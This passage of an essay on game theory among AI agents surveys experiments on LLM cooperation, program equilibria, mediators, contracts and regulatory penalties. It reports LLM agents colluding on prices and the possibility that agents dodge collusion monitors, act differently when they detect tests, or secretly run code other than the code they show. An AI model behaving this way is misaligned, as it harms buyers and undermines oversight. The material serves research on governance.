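The result behind the title concerns two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person, so the AI agents buy only from themselves and each other. Money that people spend with them never returns, and people who kept buying from AI would eventually run out. In equilibrium, people buy nothing from AI and gain nothing from it. According to the abstract, this happens in "some equilibria", but under the theorem's assumptions it happens in every equilibrium.

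The theorem supports a narrower claim than the title. Under the theorem, people end up as well off as they would be without AI, whereas in the model by Ely and Szentes they end up with nothing. Because only the long-run average counts, the theorem also gives no weight to a purchase with a large but temporary benefit, such as a cure for a disease. It assumes that people have nothing to offer that AI agents would rather buy than make. In ordinary trade, a country better at producing everything still gains by importing some goods, because that frees its own workers for what they do best. Cai and colleagues leave different kinds of products and a growing supply of money to future work.

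A follow-up, *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that only the long run matters. In one example, a person with one unit of money can spend it on AI for a benefit of 100, or on a second person's services for a benefit of 5. The AI agent would keep the money for good. The second person would spend it on the first person's services, for a benefit of 100, and the first person would have it again two rounds later. If δ is the weight of the next round, buying from the second person every time is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which exceeds 100 only if δ is above about 0.975.

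Yang and colleagues present the case where δ, which measures patience, is close to 1, and the two people trade with each other and ignore the AI agent. A less patient buyer buys from the AI instead, which leaves the other person worse off. At δ = 0.9, the buyer gains about 74 and the other person loses about 474, because the buyer's money no longer reaches them. As with automation, the buyer ignores the income that others lose.

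Both papers treat the AI agent as a trader that keeps what it earns. If the two people owned it and received its profits, the money they spent on AI would come back to them, and they would lose this reason to avoid it.

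## Testing whether AI agents behave as the models assume

Selection models work even if AI systems understand nothing, because each system simply keeps to one behaviour. Most of the other games assume players who choose well. An analyst who predicts a Nash equilibrium usually assumes that each player has

- stable aims, so that it ranks the outcomes in the same order however someone describes them;
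- correct beliefs about what the other players will do;
- the ability to find the best reply to those beliefs; and
- independence, so that its errors and random choices are unrelated to the others'.

Few predictions need all four assumptions. A prisoner's dilemma has a dominant strategy, so we can predict its outcome without knowing what each agent believes the other will do, whereas the outcome of a stag hunt depends on those beliefs. Independence matters most when agents have to spread out, as on the crowded server, or when the model relies on their errors averaging out.

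### Aims, beliefs, replies and independence

Small changes in wording can shift a language model's apparent preferences, as the pricing and race experiments found. Some of those changes amounted to new instructions, and an agent that takes more risks when told to be bold is simply following them. But Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that models' choices between gambles were similarly sensitive to the prompt and departed substantially from maximising expected utility. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites their work and treats a model's choice as a random draw rather than an exact best reply.

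Even rare errors can make a model's prediction wrong. Suppose two firms each keep review until the other drops it, then drop it permanently. If each agent drops review by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that neither does so in 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Patience doesn't protect the firms from such mistakes, but a rule that forgives a single lapse could.

Asking an agent what it believes isn't a reliable way to predict what it will do. Kang also cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities AI models report don't fit their decisions. An agent might say there is an 80% chance that its rival will keep review, which is above the two-thirds needed to make keeping review the better choice in the stag hunt, and still drop review.

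An agent can also fail to account for others reacting to the same news. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, one agent at a retailer forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. A second agent orders enough stock to meet that demand at current prices, while a third raises prices by 250%. The higher prices drive customers away, and the warehouse fills with unsold consoles. The second and third agents each responded sensibly to the forecast, but neither considered what the other would do.

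Independence often fails among copies of one model, as Ballestero and colleagues found, so an analyst should measure how alike the agents' choices are.

### Cooperation differs by model and by game

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios based on six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model answered once for each side, and the two answers together determined the outcome. An outcome counted as good if it maximised the two players' total payoff.

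| Game | Good outcomes, average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Battle of the sexes (players want to match but prefer different options) | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Pure coordination | 80% | 50% | 92% |

The sixth game, in which the players' interests don't conflict, served as a check, and the models almost always got it right. In the battle of the sexes, the average model did no better than two players flipping coins, who would match half the time.

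Models behave too differently in the prisoner's dilemma for a general claim about "AI agents" to hold. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Results for one model may also not hold for its successor. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, cooperation rose from 44% to 59% in the prisoner's dilemma but fell from 55% to 31% in the stag hunt. Providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models before the researchers could repeat the test.

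A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be reasoning well but care about the other side's payoff, in which case the analyst has written down the wrong payoffs for it. Some evidence for this comes from the written reasoning of four models, where arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common before good outcomes than before bad ones, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common. In chicken, where both copies usually gave way, each may instead have wrongly expected the other to hold firm, which would make giving way its best reply.

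Many of the models acted more selfishly when they were shown numerical payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to the stories about the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of equilibrium outcomes rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of good outcomes fell by 10.6. With only the payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Experiments that show agents a payoff table may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave at work, where they don't get one. In the pure coordination game with payoffs shown, shuffling the order of the options reduced the rate of successful matches, which had been 85%, by 10.5 percentage points, partly because models tended to pick the first option.

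These rates may not carry over to markets. The scenarios cover topics such as weapons, elections and medicine, and the model usually acts as an adviser. GPT-5.1 both wrote and selected the scenarios, although two people who sorted a sample of 30 by game agreed on 26. The main results also come from models playing with copies of themselves. Pairing different models lowered the rate of good outcomes by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

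### A proof that learning agents approach equilibrium

Kang proves that agents can end up close to a Nash equilibrium even if their choices are partly random. In the proof, each agent starts with a list of strategies its rival might be using. After every round, it shifts probability towards the strategies that predicted the rival's moves. It then draws one strategy according to these probabilities and plays the best reply to it.

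An agent that draws a single strategy can lose something compared with one that weighs them all. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives strategy k the probability p_k, the expected loss is at most

1 − Σp_k².

The limit is 0.5 when two strategies are at 50% each, and it falls to about 0.02 when one of them reaches 99%. As evidence accumulates, the agent's forecasts become accurate and its replies become nearly the best available. When this holds for all the players, their play is close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

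The proof needs several conditions:

- The game goes on indefinitely and everyone sees every move. In real markets, sellers' agents may offer private discounts that rivals never see.
- The rival's true strategy is on the agent's list, and play eventually rules out the alternatives that would call for a different reply. A rival that learns still counts as following one fixed rule, but a provider that replaces the model halfway through changes the rule itself.
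- The game isn't one of a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, where no fixed choice is stable.

Even then, the proof doesn't establish how soon the agents will reach an equilibrium or which one it will be. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the theorem's conclusion holds even if the agents defect forever, which is a coordination failure.

Kang's experiments support this. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model, played five repeated games for at least 200 rounds. They chose their moves by one of three methods: directly without reasoning, by first predicting the rival's next move, or by the full procedure from the proof. By the end, play matched some equilibrium 100% of the time in 14 of the 15 combinations of game and method. The test is lenient, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

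Kang then described a particular cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agents to expect it from their rival. In every game, agents using the two simpler methods followed the cooperative path in 0% of the final rounds, while agents using the full procedure followed it in at least 99.5%. When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the rates were 73–79% with the full procedure and at most 15% with the simpler methods.

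The language model identified the rival's strategy from a list, and separate software simulated possible replies and picked the best. The experiment therefore supports equilibrium predictions for agents that have such a planner. For a model that answers prompts without one, the experiment suggests that play will settle into an equilibrium, but often the worse one.

### Measuring the payoffs by simulation

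When nobody can write down the payoffs with confidence, researchers can measure them. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work that does this:

1. Choose a few strategies. For AI agents, each can be a complete set-up, with a model, a prompt and a length of memory.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times.
3. Enter the average payoffs in a table.
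4. Solve the table for equilibria.
5. Look for a new strategy that does better against the equilibrium, and add it.
6. Repeat until no new strategy gains much.

This method doesn't require the agents to reason well, because the simulation records what they do, including their mistakes. It instead assumes that the principals, who pick the set-ups, choose well.

In this invented example, agents for two shops, A and B, answer customers' questions for 20 days. Each agent can either check the stock before promising a delivery date or promise one at once. Suppose the simulations give these average daily profits, with shop A's first.

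| | B checks | B promises at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 50, 50 | 24, 56 |
| **A promises at once** | 56, 24 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the analyst would predict that both promise at once and earn 30. Agents could also use a conditional strategy, checking until the rival promises at once and then promising at once from the next day on. Against a rival that always promises at once, this strategy earns 24 on the first day and 30 on each of the other 19, an average of 29.7. The next table shows A's profit.

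| | B checks | B promises at once | B is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 50 | 24 | 50 |
| **A promises at once** | 56 | 30 | 31.3 |
| **A is conditional** | 50 | 29.7 | 50 |

There are now two equilibria in which both shops use the same strategy. Both can promise at once and earn 30, or both can be conditional and earn 50. Failure looked inevitable in the first table only because a strategy was missing.

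Wellman and colleagues measure how far a combination of strategies is from equilibrium by its *regret*, the most any player could gain by switching alone. When both shops use the conditional strategy, regret is zero among these three strategies. A fourth strategy, which checks for 19 days and promises at once on the last day, would earn 50.3 against a conditional rival and raise the regret to 0.3. The analyst then has to decide whether a shop would change its agent to gain 30 cents a day.

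Detecting small differences also takes many simulations. The worse equilibrium in the example depends on a daily profit of 30 being higher than one of 29.7. If average daily profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3, then 100 runs of each combination leave a standard error of 0.42 on that difference, which is too large to tell the two apart. With 2,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.09.

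Wellman and colleagues calculated what bidders earn in a series of auctions when each offers 30%, 50% or 70% of the value the next item would add to its purchases. With three bidders, the only equilibrium is for all to offer 30%. Each then earns 51.5, while one that switched to 50% would earn 44.2. In the version with five bidders, each earns 37.6 if all offer 30%, but one that switches to 50% earns 39.2, so all offering 30% is no longer an equilibrium.

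The number of simulations grows quickly with the number of agents and strategies. Twenty interchangeable agents with five strategies can form 10,626 combinations. But testing whether it is an equilibrium for every agent to use a given strategy requires simulating only five combinations: the one in which every agent uses it, and the four in which one agent switches to another strategy.

Choosing which strategies to add is harder. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) describes starting with the most obvious strategies and using each solution to identify further candidates. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) caution in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that comparisons of methods for finding new strategies are sensitive to the measure used.

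Letting a language model carry out the whole procedure can distort the results. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farming households that share water from the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. The language model's games reduced each farmer's decision to "high" or "low" water use. Farmers who chose "low" never cut their fields to zero, even as they ran out of money, and those downstream fell much deeper into debt than when an expert wrote the payoffs.

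### How a bad model shows itself

A model's prediction can rightly change between tests, because some changes to a test create a different game. For example, an auction with five bidders can have a different equilibrium from one with two. An analyst should worry if agents behave differently in the same game, or if they don't adjust when the game changes.

| What the analyst changes | If the model is right | Warning sign |
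|---|---|---|
| Wording or order of the options | Choices stay the same | Choices flip |
| Bare payoffs replace a realistic story | Choices stay the same | Agents give the textbook answer only to the bare game |
| A newer language model with the same instructions | Choices stay the same if both models pursue the same aims | The prediction reverses |
| One payoff, such as the cost of an accident | Choices change near the calculated threshold | Choices hardly change |
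| Number of agents | Choices change as the formula predicts | Choices change in the opposite direction |
| Length of memory | Threats fail once agents forget what would trigger them | Behaviour is the same without memory |

For example, the payments to prevent a shared loss should have changed with the level of risk, but they hardly did. Removing agents' memory can show why an outcome occurs. If the two shops' agents forgot everything overnight, the conditional strategy would be impossible and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Likewise, if sellers' prices stay high when their agents can't remember what rivals charged, fear of a price war can't be the reason.

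An analyst can test whether an agent is reciting a textbook answer by changing the game's payoffs but keeping its appearance. The original review game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the lone dropper's payoff falls from 5 to 3. An agent that still drops review, even when told that its rival will keep it, has probably mistaken the new game for a prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had noticed a test and adapted to it, and found such signs in only 0.34% of cases. But a model could recognise a famous game without suspecting a test, or could suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

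Changing the players' circumstances won't reveal a harm missing from the payoffs. In the expert's version of the river simulation, neighbouring households played in pairs, and neither player's payoff included the losses of households further downstream. Only the three households furthest upstream stayed out of debt. When Shi and colleagues added a charge that rose with the pair's water use, every household could keep farming and fishing, and even the richest ended with more money than before (4,620 units instead of 3,310).

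A test that ignores people outside the game can also count harmful behaviour as good. Cobben and colleagues add up the two players' payoffs, so mutual cooperation counts as good in every prisoner's dilemma. If the players were rival sellers, the same behaviour would keep prices high for buyers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Lee's pricing experiment four copies of a cheaper Claude model captured more of the extra monopoly profit than four copies of any other model. This may be a coincidence, since the two experiments used different models and tasks, but a high cooperation score is not a reason to trust an agent to set prices.

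Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages: first simulations, then an isolated copy of the real system, then a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. If two stages give different results, the analyst should find out why before going further. A pilot can still miss coordination problems, because people may watch the agents more closely during the pilot than they will afterwards.

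## Matching the remedy to the game

A remedy for coordination failure has to act on the cause, which may be what agents expect, what they earn or what they can commit to. A remedy that works in one game can be useless in another and harmful in a third, so tests should show which game the agents are playing before anyone tries to change the outcome.

### What talking can fix

Suppose that before either chooses, firm B's agent tells firm A's agent that B will keep human review. In the coordination version of the review game, A keeps review if it thinks the message is at least two-thirds likely to be true. If B expects A to believe the message, B does best to keep its word, because that earns 5 instead of 4. The message doesn't prove that B will keep review, since B would want A to keep review even if B planned to drop its own. But once both firms trust such messages, neither gains by breaking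 its word.

Talking doesn't change the dominant strategy in the original review game, which is to drop review. Even if A believes B completely, A gets 5 by dropping review and 4 by keeping it.

Sellers that compete every day can sustain many different prices but have trouble settling on one. Sending a message helps them coordinate, as it does for firms in the coordination game, but here buyers pay higher prices as a result.

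Common standards also help in some games and hurt in others. A shared driving convention would have let the two driving models clear a path for the emergency vehicle. A shared format for publishing prices could help sellers detect a rival's price cuts and so keep prices high. On a crowded server, a standard that has all agents send their requests on the hour would overload the server. A useful standard would assign agents different times.

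### Agents that read each other's code

A firm can let a rival's agent read its own agent's code before either acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each principal submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could gain by submitting a different program.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes Tennenholtz's simplest cooperative program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The next table shows A's payoff when firms can use such a program in the original review game.

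| | B always keeps review | B always drops review | B keeps review only if the code is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always keeps review** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **A always drops review** | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **A keeps review only if the code is the same** | 5 | 2 | 4 |

If both firms submit the same-code program, each gets 4. A firm that submits anything else faces a rival that drops review, so it gets 2 at most. Cooperation is an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once, because A's choice of program now affects what B does. The repeated game required a discount factor δ of at least 1/3.

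It is still an equilibrium for both firms to always drop review. But in this table, a firm never loses by switching from that strategy to the same-code program, and it gains 2 if its rival also uses the program. Selection should therefore favour the same-code program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of eight other programs, some of which reason about their opponent's code. When the programs could read one another completely, every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

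Two sellers could use the same-code program to keep a price high in a single encounter, even with no later rounds in which to punish a price cut. More generally, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself.

### Proving which code runs

A firm could show its rival the same-code program but secretly run one that always drops review. It would then get 5. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make any such swap undetected, equilibria without random choices have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both firms drop review.

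A check doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose B's program detects a swap with probability v before it acts, and never mistakes an honest program for a swapped one. Cheating is then worth

5(1 − v) + 2v = 5 − 3v,

while honesty is worth 4. Honesty is at least as good if v ≥ 1/3. This is also the threshold for δ in the repeated game, because a cheater in either case stands to gain 1 if it gets away with it and to lose 2 if it doesn't.

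Testing a rival's agent gives weaker assurance than reading its code, because an agent can pass every test and behave differently elsewhere. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real business. For a language model, even reading the code isn't enough, since its behaviour also depends on its weights, the prompt and whatever text it has read. A firm would have to prove to its rival what all of these are.

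### Programs that are almost the same

The same-code program treats a copy of itself with an extra space as a different program. If one firm installs an update a day before the other, both drop review for that day. Critch and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this test too fragile for practical use, and they study programs that look for proofs instead.

One of their programs defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is harder to predict when two copies meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, roughly 95% guessed that both would defect.

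Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so such a proof exists and both programs find it.

The opposite program cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier. Duclaux and colleagues proved, for their proof system, that the cautious program exploits the friendly one when the two meet. A principal who chose the friendlier-sounding program would therefore do worse.

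Searching for proofs can take a very long time, although a designer could supply the right proof in advance. A program can also simulate its opponent. Two programs that do this could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without simulating. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead has language models interpret the other side's code. This works with near-copies but loses the guarantee against exploitation, because a language model can misread code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read each other's code, and populations of such agents reached approximate program equilibria.

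Partial information may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable opponent, removing 47% of the uncertainty still led to mutual defection in every equilibrium. Removing 48% made full cooperation possible, and every simulated population reached it. This sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, and the programs are far simpler than language models. The result gives firms that want to keep review a reason to reveal more about their agents, but it also gives a regulator worried about collusion a reason to have sellers reveal less to one another.

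### Mediators and contracts

Firms that don't want to show their code can hand the decision to a *mediator*, a third party that publishes its rule in advance. In the review game, the mediator keeps review for both firms if both delegate to it, and drops review for a firm that delegates alone. Delegating then gives the same payoffs as running the same-code program. The firms no longer have to inspect each other's agents, but they do have to trust the mediator.

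A *contract* changes the payoffs instead. Suppose a firm that drops review alone has to pay f to the firm that keeps it.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 4, 4 | f, 5 − f |
| **A drops review** | 5 − f, f | 2, 2 |

If f is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If f is between 1 and 2, it becomes a coordination game in which both firms may still drop review, so the payment needs to be combined with communication between them. If f is above 2, keeping review is a dominant strategy, and the payment works without communication. The contract also needs someone who can observe whether a firm dropped review and make it pay if it did.

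*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such mechanisms in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

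Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Some models had usually cooperated in the story-based tests by Cobben and colleagues, so the instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference.

With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see its new partner's record. For mediators and contracts, every model proposed one, all the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one. Payoffs in the next table are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

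| Mechanism | Score with all six models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records as well | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation among selfish players, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each. Theory therefore doesn't explain why reputation did so much worse than repetition. One clue is that, under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The order of the best three mechanisms is less certain, since the reported margin is ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediators.

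Selection raised the scores largely by removing models that used the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice and then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to a market in which principals notice poor results and change models, but the employees in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker agent.

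Contracts also divided the gains unequally. When all models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56.

Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms in a stag hunt too. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they made a simple game too complicated for these models. They also warn that the same tools could help agents collude. A contract that makes a seller pay its rival for undercutting is a cartel agreement, which courts can refuse to enforce, but two programs that cooperate when their code matches could collude without a court.

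### Public rules with penalties

To stop sellers from cooperating, a regulator has to make cooperation less profitable. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment from January 2026 in which two language-model agents repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products. Agents in such a market can collude by each specialising in a different product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

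| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Public rules with penalties | 5.6% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Under the public rules, a program without a language model looked for signs of collusion, such as high market concentration. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and in the worst case a suspension. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

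The idea behind the penalties is that collusion doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. All three numbers have to cover the same period. If collusion adds $100 a round and it takes five rounds to gather evidence, the extra profit is $500. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty then has to be at least $1,000.

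The threat of penalties alone was not enough, since the system issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Agents under the public rules also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

A more serious problem is that the measures of collusion closely resembled the signals that triggered penalties. Agents could have learned to avoid the signals while still restricting output, and the researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but some of that drop came from fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained. The experiment also had only two firms.

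These rules would be a poor fit for a coordination game. One warning sign was firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time. Firms that all adopt a safety standard also act alike, and a regulator who punished them for it would discourage the outcome people want.

### Keeping a crash inside the agents' market

It may be possible to protect people outside an agent economy even if nobody can prevent a failure among the agents. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *permeability* for how much a sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, because agents will trade in existing markets. A shock like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse, could then spread to ordinary businesses.

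One proposal is for agents to trade in their own currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $10 million, and each holder may convert 2% of its original balance into dollars per day. Even in a panic, holders can convert at most $200,000 on the first day, which gives people time to respond. But a shop that has earned credits needs 50 days to convert them all, and it loses money if they fall in value during that time.

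A limit meant as a safeguard could create the incentives of a bank run, depending on its details. If all holders shared a daily quota of $200,000 and the first to ask got the money, each would have a reason to convert before the others.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from what it does for people outside. They also point out that no single actor controls permeability. A firm that lets its agents trade freely can win customers from firms that accept limits, while everyone shares the risk of a crash. Limiting permeability is therefore a social dilemma, and voluntary limits are likely to fail for the same reason that both firms dropped review.

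### Remedies for each game

The evidence that a remedy works should come from the outcome people care about, not from the signal that triggers the remedy.

| Game or problem | Remedy | Who must act | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Communication or a common standard | Firms, marketplaces or standards bodies | Agents reach the better equilibrium and return to it after mistakes |
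| Crowded resource | Assigned turns | The operator of the resource | Overloads are rarer than with independent coin flips, and few slots stay empty |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Same-code programs, a mediator or a contract | Both principals, and someone who can verify code or enforce payments | Agents cooperate even when defecting alone would have paid without the remedy |
| Excessive automation | A tax on automated tasks | Government | Automation falls and firms' joint profit rises, counting tax revenue they get back |
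| Shared resource that regrows | Enforceable limits on use | The owner, or all users together | The stock lasts even when a selfish newcomer joins |
| Race | A pacing agreement with early detection of cheating | All leading rivals and outside evaluators | Followers slow down once they catch up |
| Contest for speed | Comparing offers in batches | Marketplaces and makers of buying agents | Spending on speed falls and cheaper offers win more sales |
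| Collusion between sellers | Penalties, or limits on what sellers know about one another | Regulators and marketplaces | Prices move towards an independent estimate of the competitive price |
| Selection of harmful AI systems | Transparency about what each machine produces, with prices that reflect it | Buyers and developers | Systems with small harmful deviations don't gain market share |
| Crash that spreads to outsiders | Limits on exchange with the human economy | Regulators and all firms that connect the two | In a trial crash, outside businesses can still pay their bills |
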